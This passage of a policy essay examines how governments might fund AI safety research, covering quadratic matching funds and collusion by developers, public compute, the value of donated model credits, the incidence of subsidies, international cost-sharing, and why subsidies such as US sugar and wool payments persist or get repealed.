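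The commitment deserves only part of the credit, because pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage development when its designers chose them. They had first considered malaria, where the science was much further behind. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), Kremer, Levin and Snyder find that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (2025), Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim think such commitments are very promising but need other measures alongside them.

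Most AI safety research is closer to the malaria case, because nobody can write a contract for "a method that keeps superhuman AI under control" and know when a supplier has met it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests purchase commitments for things engineers can specify, such as secure computing clusters for training large models. Standard tests that a government will need for every new model would also qualify.

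### Matching funds and the quadratic rule

Matching funds add public money to what private contributors give. In the simplest version, the government adds £1 for every £1 they give, so if a company gives £1 million to a project it would have funded anyway, the project gets another £1 million from the government.

Trout proposes a different formula for AI safety research, called quadratic funding. It comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. If contributors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

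*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

and the government pays the difference between *F* and what the contributors gave. Suppose one person gives £10,000. The square root is 100, and 100 squared is £10,000, so the government adds nothing. Now suppose 100 people give £100 each, which is the same total. Each square root is 10, the roots add up to 1,000, and 1,000 squared is £1 million. The government adds £990,000.

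The rule is so generous to large groups because their members have the most reason to let others pay. Suppose an extra £1 of research is worth 2p to each of the 100 people. Together they gain £2, but no one will pay £1 to receive 2p. Under the quadratic rule, an extra £1 from any one of them adds about £100 to the project, which is worth £2 to that person. They all therefore have a reason to give more until an extra £1 of research is worth only £1 to the whole group, which in theory is the right amount of funding.

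In Trout's version, the contributors are AI developers, and the fees they pay for training large models fund the top-ups. If five developers each give £1 million to a project, it receives £25 million in total. If one developer gives £5 million to a project that benefits only that developer, the project receives £5 million and no public money. The scheme works well for research that developers neglect because rivals would share the benefit. It does less for research that protects people outside the industry, since a project that no developer supports gets nothing. Trout relies on the fees to encourage developers to support such research, because they could lower their fees by reducing the risk.

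### How contributors can cheat

The rule assumes that contributors act separately. A developer that would get no top-up on £5 million could give £1 million through each of five subsidiaries and collect a £20 million top-up. Two developers could also fund each other's projects. Suppose each plans to spend £2 million on its own project, which would earn no top-up. If each instead gives £1 million to its own project and £1 million to the other's, both projects receive £4 million. Each developer still spends £2 million, but the government adds £4 million in total.

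Buterin and colleagues point out that such deals tempt each side to cheat. If one of the two developers puts its whole £2 million into its own project while the other keeps its promise, the cheat's project receives about £5.8 million and the other's only £1 million. This temptation gives some protection against such deals in a single round, but less when a few developers meet every year and can punish a cheat the next time.

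The main real-world test of quadratic funding is Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two of its rounds, which lasted 19 and 16 days. In the main categories, the matching money ran out in less than four days, and the platform then had to scale down every project's share. At least 20% of the contributions that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated. Trading favours would produce this pattern, though some of the teams may simply have liked each other's work.

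For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin funding rounds, and six complained that Gitcoin's original funding rule favoured the most popular projects. A revised rule that accounts for connections between contributors has since been used in 89% of the platform's rounds. Weyl helped invent the original rule, which makes his criticism of it more persuasive.

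*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examined five cryptocurrency organisations and found that a square-root voting rule cut the cost of outvoting honest members more than a thousandfold if an attacker could pose as many people. Governments can check the identities of five AI developers much more easily, so collusion is the greater danger for Trout's plan. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) calculated that two colluding voters can each raise their power by about 41% under a similar rule, even when nobody can fake an identity.

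Gitcoin's matching pools are usually $50,000 to $200,000, far smaller than a national safety budget. A government that wants to try the rule could start with a pool of about that size, limit how much any project can receive, and count companies with the same owner as one.

### Free computing

Governments can also give researchers time on public computers. Computing is easier to track than most things a subsidy might pay for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that officials can measure computing and exclude people from using it, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Researchers also can't easily divert computing time to other purposes, as a university might with cash.

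But the number of chips someone used doesn't show whether the work made AI safer or just stronger. This matters because, in the model of computing prices discussed earlier, cheap computing for any purpose can raise the risk. A government that owns the machines can at least require users to describe each job and can inspect a sample of the jobs.

Free computing also attracts heavy demand. In three months, Britain's offer to AI start-ups drew over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours on AI chips, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average application was therefore for about as much computing as 38 chips could supply running nonstop for a year. These requests don't show what the computing is worth, because applicants would ask for less if they had to pay.

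Officials have to ration public computing time. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* lists four criteria: relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for computing. Trust and assurance is one of several focus areas, but a company can also qualify by building a more powerful model. A safety programme would need its own share of that time and its own reviewers.

### What £200 million of credits is worth

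Companies can also give public bodies support in kind, as OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits and technical support, according to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Both will also give the lab special access to their models. None of this is cash, as EconoTimes notes, so the lab can't use it to pay scientists or buy laboratory equipment.

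The credits are worth what the lab would have paid for the same things. If it would have spent £40 million of its own money on AI models, the first £40 million of credits is as good as cash. If it values the remaining £160 million at 25p in the pound, the full £200 million of credits is worth £80 million to the lab.

The lab may struggle to use all of the credits. If it employed 100 researchers for five years, the credits would come to £400,000 per researcher each year, more than twice what a mid-level researcher at the UK AI Security Institute costs. AI agents can use up credits quickly, but people still have to plan and check the agents' work. The special access could be more valuable than the credits if it includes models that the companies don't sell.

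OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said what the credits will cost them. If they spend 40p to provide £1 of model use and have chips to spare, £200 million of credits costs them £80 million. If their chips are all in use, they also lose sales to other customers, and the cost approaches £200 million. It is therefore misleading to add the credits to the government's £100 million for the lab and call it a £300 million lab.

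The gift could also make the lab dependent on two companies whose models may increase biological risks. These companies already have close connections with government. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs, used to advise the Prime Minister on AI. The government could reduce this dependence by keeping enough cash to buy models from other suppliers, and by agreeing in writing that neither company can withdraw its credits because of what the lab publishes.

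## Who gains and who pays

If a government gives tenants £100 a month towards their rent and landlords respond by raising rents by £70, the landlords end up with most of the money. Economists use the term "incidence" to describe who gains from a subsidy, or bears a tax, once wages and prices have adjusted.

The side of the market that finds it harder to adjust gets more of a subsidy. Take a tax credit that makes safety researchers cheaper to employ. Let *S* be the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises by 1%, and *D* the percentage by which employers want more of them when their cost falls by 1%. The researchers' share of the subsidy is

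*D* / (*D* + *S*)

If *S* is 0.5 and *D* is 1.5, pay rises by 75p for each £1 of subsidy, and employers keep 25p. If training programmes raised *S* to 1.5, pay would rise by only 50p. Goolsbee's evidence that research money raises scientists' pay fits the formula when *S* is small. There seem to be no estimates of *S* or *D* for AI safety researchers.

### Following £100 of a grant

An average Alignment Project award is about 82% cash and 18% computing, if the programme's total includes Amazon's cloud credits. Suppose a British university spends all the cash on research associates, at the pay and overhead rates used earlier. Each £100 then splits roughly as follows:

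| Who receives it | Amount | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, as take-home pay and pensions | £49 | Whatever exceeds their next-best job |
| The Treasury, as income tax and national insurance | £19 | Whatever it would not have collected anyway |
| The cloud supplier | £18 | Its profit on the computing |
| The university, as overheads | £14 | Whatever exceeds its real costs |

Accounts and tax rules are enough to estimate how much money each party receives, but the gains are much smaller. A researcher on £48,500 who could have earned £46,000 elsewhere gains £2,500, or about £3 of the £100. If a third of the price of computing is profit, the supplier gains £6. In this programme Amazon donates the credits, so it profits only if the researchers later become paying customers.

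Companies spend their research money differently from universities. In a survey used for the British tax authority's *Regional information on corporate tax reliefs*, firms spent 55% of their qualifying research budgets on their own staff, 22% on subcontractors, 15% on software and consumables, and 7% on workers from outside suppliers. A tax credit for safety research would therefore probably send more money to other businesses than a university grant does.

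AI developers are not in the table, but they also gain, because they can use published results free of charge. If £100 of grants pays for a test that five developers would each have spent £40 to build, they save £200 between them. The gains from a grant can therefore exceed its cost. A funder could estimate these savings by asking developers what they would otherwise have spent. OpenAI paid about a fifth of the cost of the Alignment Project, and its rivals can use the results for free. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, OpenAI regards the project as a complement to its own alignment work.

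The public probably gains the most, but nobody can estimate its share well. Some beneficiaries belong to recognisable groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people harmed by fake intimate images, a harm that the developer of the system does not bear. For catastrophes, the benefit depends on how far the research lowers the risk, a number missing from all the break-even calculations. We can still say roughly where the benefit falls. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so if a British grant lowers the risk equally everywhere, more than 99% of the lives it saves are abroad.

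### Who benefits from ordinary research subsidies

Research subsidies tend to raise the pay of people who already earn more than most taxpayers. Tavakoli (2024), in *R&D Expenditures, Rents, and Wage Inequality*, studied a Canadian tax credit worth 35% of smaller firms' research spending, up to a limit. The limit shrinks as a firm's income rises, and Tavakoli compared firms just below and just above the income at which it reaches zero. At research-intensive firms, a 10% higher limit raised the earnings of existing staff by 0.7% on average and of high-skill staff by 1.6%, with no significant change for low-skill staff.

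Grants have a similar effect, though some of the money may make up for low pay in the past. *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* (Howell and Brown, 2023) found that research grants to small American firms immediately raised average earnings by 2.9%. Only people who already worked at the firm benefited, and those who had been there longest gained most. Howell and Brown think many of them had accepted low pay while the firm was short of cash.

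Poorer taxpayers might still gain if the research makes the whole economy grow, but this isn't guaranteed. Basu and Getachew's *Redistributive Innovation Policy, Inequality and Efficiency* presents a theoretical model in which public research for high-tech sectors, funded by income tax, can raise or lower growth and welfare.

British research tax relief goes mainly to the richest part of the country. Companies in London, the South East and the East of England claimed 63% of the £8.2 billion of relief in 2024–25, though only a little over a third of the population lives there (Young, 2026, *Nearly half of £8.2bn R&D tax relief*). These figures probably overstate how much of the research happens in those regions, because they count companies by registered office.

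Public research money is less concentrated. About 51% of publicly funded research took place in the same three regions in 2021–22, according to ONS's *UK public-funded gross regional capital and non-capital expenditure on research and development* (2024). In 2023–24 UKRI invested more outside those regions than in them for the first time under its current method of counting. One software company has proposed a higher rate of tax relief for research staff outside London and the South East. This makes less sense for safety research, because there are few suitable teams and the public benefits equally wherever they work.

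Large firms get most of the money. The extreme case is Britain's Patent Box, which lowers the tax rate on profits from patents. Large companies are 28% of its users and get 95% of the relief, according to Mondaq's *Patent Box Relief Passes £2 Billion As Take-up Continues To Grow*. Research relief is more widely spread, but London Loves Business' *UK business R&D spending climbs to £51bn as companies increase investment* reports that large firms still account for £30.2 billion of the £51 billion of qualifying spending.

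Small firms can also get less from the same rule. A firm that makes no profit has no tax bill to reduce, so it may wait years to use its credits. In *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) calculated that American firms received an average of 36 cents in tax benefits per dollar of research, while young, small, loss-making firms received 23 cents. Paying credits in cash would help these firms most, but Coughter, summarising the study, notes that much of the money would go to large companies, which make the overwhelming majority of claims.

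Large firms seem to do less with subsidies than small firms do. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) used changes in European rules on which areas could receive investment subsidies. It found that a ten-percentage-point rise in the maximum subsidy increased manufacturing employment by 10%, but only at small firms. Large firms took the money without expanding. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* (Ugur and Trushin) followed 43,650 British firms from 1998 to 2012 and found that subsidies were less likely to produce extra research at larger, older and more research-intensive firms.

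The leading AI developers are large and research-intensive, so a general subsidy for safety research would probably go to the firms where it adds least. Ugur and Trushin also found that subsidies led to less additional research when they funded basic research, and much safety research is basic. Because their sample covers firms, this finding is a reason for caution about funding basic safety work at companies, but it is weak evidence about universities.

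### Tax, borrowing or a levy

If the British government raised £100 million a year by increasing everyone's income tax bill by the same percentage, someone earning £30,000 would pay about £1 more a year, and someone earning £100,000 about £8 more. A sales tax would take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend more of what they earn. Hardly anyone would notice either tax at this scale, but the choice between them would matter a great deal at Jones's 1% of GDP.

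Borrowing moves the cost to later taxpayers. A government that borrows £100 million at 4% and repays it over 20 years pays about £7.4 million a year, or £147 million in total. Borrowing is fair if the people who repay the debt also benefit from the research, as they would from a safer way of building AI that developers still use in 20 years. Current taxpayers should pay for a test of a model that its developer replaces within a year, because such a test would usually be of no use to later taxpayers.

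If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, taxpayers in 20 years will be about 35% richer, so asking them to pay more through government borrowing seems reasonable. But the argument for borrowing also needs evidence that the research is likely to have lasting value. The aim of preventing extinction isn't enough to justify borrowing for all of it, because everyone who repays the debt will have survived, whether or not the research helped.

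A levy on developers falls on some mix of their investors, staff and customers. In Tsoy's model, a fee for each token raises the cost of every use, so firms that buy AI use less of it and produce less. A flat subscription doesn't change how much they use or produce. The model covers fees charged by a provider, but Tsoy notes that the same logic applies to taxes. Customers would probably bear part of a levy on usage, while a fixed annual charge would fall mostly on investors, at least until it drove a developer out of the market. A British levy on American developers would also make some American shareholders pay. That may be popular in Britain, and it isn't obviously unfair, given how much Americans would gain from British research.

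### Rich and poor lives

The value of a statistical life depends on what people would pay for safety, and rich people can pay more. Suppose a programme lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and that a person earning £20,000 would pay £100 for this and a person earning £180,000 would pay £900. If a government valued each life by what that person would pay, it would price the first person's life at £1 million and the second's at £9 million, and would favour programmes that protect the rich.

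Most governments avoid this by using one average for everybody, here £5 million. This treats lives equally, but it can make poor people pay for more safety than they want. A programme that costs £400 a person passes the test, because the two people together value it at £1,000 and it costs £800. If each pays a flat £400, the poorer person loses £300 and the richer one gains £500. If each pays 0.4% of their income instead, the poorer person pays £80 and the richer one £720, which covers the cost and leaves both better off. Equal protection is therefore fairest when people pay for it through a tax that rises with income.

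The same issue arises between countries. People in poor countries would pay less for a given fall in risk because they have less money, not because their lives matter less. Research on preventing a worldwide catastrophe can't protect the rich without protecting the poor, so this difference in willingness to pay mainly affects who should fund the research. It matters more for everyday harms, where a funder that relied on willingness to pay might test chatbots only in the languages of rich countries.

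### Which safety knowledge is a global public good

Researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions apply the idea of a public good to the whole world in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025). A stable climate is the usual example, since every country benefits from it. If safer AI is similar, each country can benefit from safety that others pay for, so each is tempted to spend too little, which economists call free-riding.

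Only part of safety work fits the label. Computing, money and specialists don't, since a researcher who works for one country isn't available to another. The knowledge they produce fits better, but some of it also helps to build stronger AI, and governments may not want rivals to have that. Blomquist and colleagues separate the two kinds of work:

| Easier to separate from stronger AI | Closely tied to stronger AI |
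|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
| Procedures for testing safety | Tests that need sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Work that makes systems more reliable |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Ways to supervise AI that may also improve its abilities |

It is not always clear which work is separable. Blomquist and colleagues count tools for explaining AI behaviour as separable, but also warn that a better understanding of models' inner workings could lead to riskier applications. A country can also keep separable work secret. A test that the British institute shares only with selected agencies is what economists call a club good, because all the members can use it without using it up, but outsiders can't use it.

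Even so, rivals could probably share plenty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give little competitive advantage and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

Blomquist and colleagues warn that if AI safety is labelled a global public good, and so everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may feel less responsible for it. Companies might also do less research if they had to give away the results. The paper recommends no particular policy, but a levy on developers would address the first concern, because the companies that create the risk would pay for the research even if the results were free to everyone.

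### Two countries and one project

Suppose a project costs 10 and would benefit each of two countries by 6. Neither will pay for it alone, because a country that did would lose 4. If they pay 5 each, both gain 1. They can agree that each will pay only if the other does. Neither then has a reason to pull out, because the project would collapse.

Sharing is harder when each country runs its own project. Suppose both can fund a project like this one, and the benefits add up:

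| | B funds its project | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds its project** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 4, B gains 6 |
| **A does not** | A gains 6, B loses 4 | Neither gains |

Country A is better off not paying, whatever country B does, and the same is true of B. So neither pays and both get nothing, although each would gain 2 if both paid. A joint fund helps because it replaces two separate decisions with one that depends on both countries.

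A large country may have enough at stake to pay alone. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $10 billion programme breaks even for the United States if it lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000. Britain has about a fifth as many people, so at the same value per life, the same programme would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 13,000 to break even for Britain. Yet Britain's institute has several times the budget of its American counterpart, so who pays depends on more than the size of the benefit.

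The best way for countries to share costs also depends on the work. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish problems that one breakthrough could solve from those where everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. For the first kind, countries should pool money and give it to the best teams anywhere. For the second, rich governments may have to pay for testing and monitoring abroad, since spending more at home would not improve safety there.

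Fear of falling behind also discourages cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think others won't follow. This is a bigger problem for rules than for research grants, which don't directly slow developers.

### How countries already share the cost

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of a shared fund. Its first grants went to projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Its partners include Canadian and Australian public bodies. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, Canada promised C$1 million when the partners' total was C$29 million, so its share was about 3%.

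Canada's money seems to go largely to Canadian projects. By Brooks's figures, the four Canadian projects get C$660,000 in total for the first year, with a possible second year. Funding research at home makes the contribution easier to defend to Canadian voters, and the results are still available to everyone. But if every partner insisted on funding its own researchers, the programme would have to pass over better projects elsewhere.

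Other cooperation involves sharing work instead of money. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to exchange information and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Britain also planned to publish its best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Publishing it would let other countries avoid repeating work that British taxpayers have already funded.

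Canada and Germany each promised about half of the C$300 million for LawZero, the largest shared commitment. Germany's economy is about twice the size of Canada's, so Germany would have paid about two-thirds if they had split the amount by national income. But LawZero is based in Montréal, so Canada will collect much of the income tax and keep many of the skilled jobs. Those local gains may make an equal split reasonable.

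## Why subsidies outlast their reasons

People who gain from a subsidy have a reason to defend it, and they often keep defending it after it has stopped serving the public. So a subsidy may not be worth starting, even if its early years would be worth the money. Suppose a testing programme costs £20 million a year and brings benefits of £40 million a year for five years, after which AI has changed so much that the tests are useless. By then the country has gained a net £100 million. If the programme then runs for another 15 years and achieves nothing, the country loses £300 million. A government that sees more than a one-in-three chance of this shouldn't start the programme.

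Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why subsidies last, and they disagree about which subsidies are hardest to remove.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups defend their interests better than large ones. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer gets the benefit of the tariff whether or not he pays dues to a lobbying organisation, and his dues are very unlikely to decide the outcome. So a self-interested farmer keeps his money, and if they all do the same, nobody lobbies.

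Free-riding is less of an obstacle to lobbying when few firms benefit. Suppose £1 million of lobbying would win an industry a subsidy worth £10 million. If the industry has two equal firms, each gains £5 million and would pay for the lobbying by itself. If it has 100 equal firms, each gains £100,000 and none would pay for it alone. An industry with one very large firm can also succeed, because that firm may pay for all the lobbying even if the small ones contribute nothing.

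American sugar fits the theory well. *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, estimates that import limits and price supports bring sugar producers $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year and cost consumers $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The cost to consumers is about $8 to $11 per American, too little to make anyone join a campaign. Cane and beet growers earn less than 1% of American farmers' sales revenue, yet Congress has renewed the current programme repeatedly since 1981. Officials must also by law run it at no cost to the federal budget as far as they can, so people pay most of the cost through food prices without noticing.

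Large groups can overcome the problem by offering members something that non-members can't get, which Olson calls a selective incentive. American farm organisations, for example, collected much of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that associated co-operatives and insurers paid to farmers.

Size can also be an advantage. Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) shows that larger groups lobby more effectively if the cost to each person rises steeply enough with effort. Suppose each person's cost is the square of the amount of lobbying they do. One person who does 100 units bears a cost of 10,000, while ten people who do 10 units each bear a total cost of 1,000. When costs rise at least this fast, the larger group does better even if its members must divide the winnings.

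*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) points out a more basic gap in Olson's account. If farmers are organised well enough to keep a subsidy, they should have been able to obtain it in the first place. The theory therefore explains which groups get subsidies, but not why having a subsidy this year makes one more likely next year.

### Gains built into prices

Gordon Tullock offered one explanation in 1975. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each licence raises its holder's income by £10,000 a year. If investors expect a 5% return, a licence sells for about £200,000. The drivers who received the first licences for free gain a lot when they sell. A later driver who borrows £200,000 to buy one pays £10,000 a year in interest, so the licence leaves that driver no better off.

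Suppose a driver buys a taxi licence from its original holder for £200,000. If the city then lets anyone drive a taxi, the driver loses £200,000 and the original holder keeps the profit. Tullock (1975) argues in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that many programmes no longer make their apparent beneficiaries better off than normal, but ending them would impose large losses. Carden and Moore (2025) explain in *The transitional gains trap* that this is why people fight to keep privileges that earn them only an ordinary return.

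The trap also applies to skills. *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock, 1986) considers the early students of South Carolina's state university, who gained because degrees were scarce. More people then enrolled, until graduates were no better off than if they had gone straight to work. The university still cost the state money, but closing it would have hurt its current students. This account of higher education is doubtful because it leaves out most of what students learn, but the mechanism could apply to safety research. If public grants raise researchers' pay, people will spend years on doctorates to get it. They would lose part of that investment if the grants ended, even if the higher pay had only just made the training worthwhile.

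### Voters who don't know whether they would win

Reforms can also fail because people don't know how they would fare. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, demonstrate this with a vote on a reform such as cutting a tariff. Their numbers work as follows for 100 voters:

- 40 people work in industries that the reform would help, and each would gain £200.
- 60 people work in the protected industry. The reform would lead 20 of them to better jobs, so they would also gain £200 each. The other 40 would lose £200 each.
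- In total, 60 people would gain and 40 would lose, and the country would be £4,000 better off.

If everyone knew whether they would win or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose the 60 people in the protected industry know only that a third of them will win. Each then has a one-in-three chance of gaining £200 and a two-in-three chance of losing £200, an average loss of about £67. Even if no voter is irrational or afraid of risk, all 60 vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 votes to 40.

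Uncertainty can also help a bad reform to pass. Suppose 10 people are certain to gain £300. Of the other 90, 20 would gain £300 and 70 would lose £67, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain about £15, so everyone votes for the reform. The 70 who lose then find out and can vote to reverse it, whereas voters who reject a good reform never find out what they missed. Over time, this difference favours existing policy.

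Fernandez and Rodrik support the argument with trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed all of these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became their strongest defender. Four well-known successes can't show how often this happens, and business owners may simply have adapted to a change they couldn't stop.

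### Investment made to fit a subsidy

Coate and Morris think a subsidy lasts because people spend money to benefit from it. In their model, a firm can work in either of two industries and pays a cost each time it switches. A politician can favour one industry with a policy such as a tariff. The politician cares about national income but also accepts political contributions.

Suppose the firm earns 10 from exports. It would earn 15 from goods protected by a tariff, or 6 from the same goods without it. Switching products costs 3, and the tariff costs citizens 12. The politician will accept a loss of 2 in national income for each 1 of contributions.

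| | The firm still makes exports | The firm has already switched |
|---|---|---|
| Its profit with the tariff | 12 | 15 |
| Its profit without the tariff | 10 | 7 |
| The most it would pay for the tariff | 2 | 8 |
| Loss of national income from the tariff | 10 | 4 |
| Contribution the politician needs | 5 | 2 |
| Does the politician choose the tariff? | No | Yes |

A firm that has already switched has more to gain from keeping the tariff, because losing it would mean paying to switch back. Keeping the tariff also does less extra damage, since the country has already borne the cost of the first switch. So a tariff that the firm couldn't have bought at the start can survive once it exists. If switching cost nothing, the tariff's history would make no difference.

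In Coate and Morris's model, subsidies last longer when they lead people to make larger investments that they can't recover. Coate and Morris say that the result depends on the assumption that the citizens who pay for the tariff don't lobby against it. In their model, organised taxpayers would prevent any policy that made the country poorer.

A government that expects a temporary subsidy to become permanent may refuse to start it, even when everyone would gain from having it for a few years. The testing programme at the start of this section is an example. The tendency of subsidies to persist can therefore lead governments to spend too little as well as too much.

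### Programmes that create their own supporters

A programme can also create an interest group. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews several American cases. After the Civil War, veterans organised to demand better pensions once Congress had begun making existing ones more generous. Farm policy in the 1930s united large Southern cotton growers with prosperous Midwestern corn and wheat farmers, and their organisation, the American Farm Bureau Federation, became very influential in Congress. The main lobby for older Americans, now called AARP, attracted members by selling health insurance that covered gaps in the government's provision.

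People also make plans around a programme. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired, and expect the next generation to do the same for them. If the government replaced this system with private savings, current workers would have to pay for their parents' retirement and save for their own. Pierson argues that this made privatisation unthinkable under President Reagan. Britain's earnings-related state pension was much less developed, so Margaret Thatcher's government was able to move people towards private pensions.

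Shared tools can have a milder version of this effect. If most safety institutes build their tests with Inspect, the British institute's free software, each will find it hard to switch and so would have a reason to ask Britain to keep maintaining Inspect.

New programmes can create opponents too. American business groups grew stronger in the 1970s because new regulations affected many industries at once and gave them a common cause. Pierson accepts that examples of both kinds are easy to find and that nobody knew how common each was.

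### What close votes show

It is hard to tell whether a policy survives because it already exists or because people keep wanting it. For his Stanford dissertation, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff separated the two by tracing more than 800 policies put to referendums in American states since 1900. Each vote came within 2.5 percentage points of the result needed to pass. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, so any large difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the first one having passed.

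Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRISS found that policies that narrowly passed were about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later than policies that narrowly failed. After a century, just under 80% of those that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually became law did so within the first few decades, and after that the gap hardly changed.

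Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. He found no evidence that voters grew to like policies once they were in force, or that policies built up their own support. This counts against Pierson's account as a general rule, although many of the policies in the study didn't pay anyone and so had no recipients who could organise to defend them. The size of a policy's effect on the state budget didn't predict how long it lasted either, which is some evidence against theories that explain persistence by the money at stake.

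Some policies persist less than average. In comments on *How long do policy changes matter*, an online summary of the study, Freitas-Groff notes that failed taxes and failed bills in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, probably because legislators can bargain over the details. Policies that got more news coverage before the campaign also persisted less. In a simulation, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years for policies with more than 55% support, because popular policies that failed tended to pass eventually.

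Supporters who lose a close vote can also try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study local votes on land conservation. For every 100 narrow defeats, places later held about 50 more votes and passed about 28 more measures, so most of the original effect remained.

These results apply directly to laws that stay in force until someone repeals them. Annual funding, by contrast, stops unless a legislature votes for it again, but legislators often save effort by repeating the previous year's figure. Congress gave the US AI centre the same sum three years running, even though AI models changed enormously over that period. Inattention may therefore protect a safety budget from cuts but also keep it from growing.

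### Two American subsidies that kept coming back

Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 and set it to expire at the end of 1985. Such an expiry date, called a sunset clause, is meant to make legislators check whether a programme still deserves its money. Congress extended the credit more than a dozen times, often after it had already lapsed, and made it permanent in December 2015. Companies lost the credit for good only once, for research they did in the year from July 1995.

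Olson's theory explains much of this. A few large companies do a great deal of research, and they formed a coalition to lobby for renewal. Temporary extensions also made the credit look cheap, because each one added only a year or two of cost to the budget forecasts. Making it permanent was forecast to cost more than $100 billion over ten years.

However, the credit is a weak example of a subsidy outliving its purpose. The spillovers that justified it in 1981 still exist, so Congress may have kept it partly because the arguments for it were good. The same companies also lost a related tax break for several years, despite being well organised. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction for their research costs over at least five years instead of taking it at once. Their organisation helped them regain the immediate deduction for research in the United States, but Congress didn't restore it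 until July 2025.

In 1954 the US Congress set up payments to wool producers on the grounds that wool was an essential and strategic commodity, according to Carol Canada's *Farm Commodity Programs* (2005). It also paid mohair producers, without giving any similar reason. In 1993 Congress passed *Public Law 103-130* (1993), which repealed the programme from the end of 1995 and barred the agriculture secretary from making loans or payments for wool or mohair under any law.

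The ban didn't last, because one Congress can't prevent a later one from reversing its decisions. Producers received special aid for 1999 and 2000, and the 2002 farm bill created a new support programme (Congressional Research Service, *Wool and Mohair Price Support*). The current law runs to the 2031 crop year (Farm Service Agency, *Wool and Mohair Program*).

The new support is narrower than the old. The original payments gave more to farmers who sold their wool at higher prices. The current programme offers loans, and makes payments when the market price falls below a set rate. The American Sheep Industry Association's *Wool LDP* shows a payment of about 30 cents a pound for ungraded wool, the difference between the set rate of 55 cents and a market price of about 25 cents. It shows no payment for several finer grades. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in Congress, where defeated proposals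 often return in a weaker form.

The wool subsidy also shows that a subsidy's supporters remain after its repeal. Sheep farmers still had their flocks, land and a trade association. Taxpayers had no organisation watching for the payments to return, and farm bills are so large that few people would have noticed a small section on wool.

### Subsidies that governments did remove

New Zealand cut farm subsidies much further than the United States did. A new Labour government took office in 1984 during a currency crisis, and within a few years it ended nearly all support for farmers, including price supplements, cheap loans and fertiliser subsidies. Sheep farmers had depended heavily on this money. Government support is now about 1% of farm revenue, among the lowest shares in the developed world.

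The price of farmland dropped steeply, as Tullock's theory predicts. Farmers who had recently borrowed to buy land at prices inflated by subsidies suffered most. The government reduced some of their debts and gave grants to people who left farming. The share of farmers who lost their farms is usually estimated at about 1%, far fewer than many had feared. Farmers' leaders later defended the reform, much like the business groups in the countries that Fernandez and Rodrik discuss.

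New Zealand's farmers were well organised and had invested heavily, so most of the theories above would have predicted that their subsidies would survive. But the crisis weakened their position by making the old policy look unaffordable, and Labour relied little on rural votes. The government was also cutting protection for manufacturers, which was likely to make farmers' equipment cheaper and made it harder for them to say that they alone were being treated unfairly.

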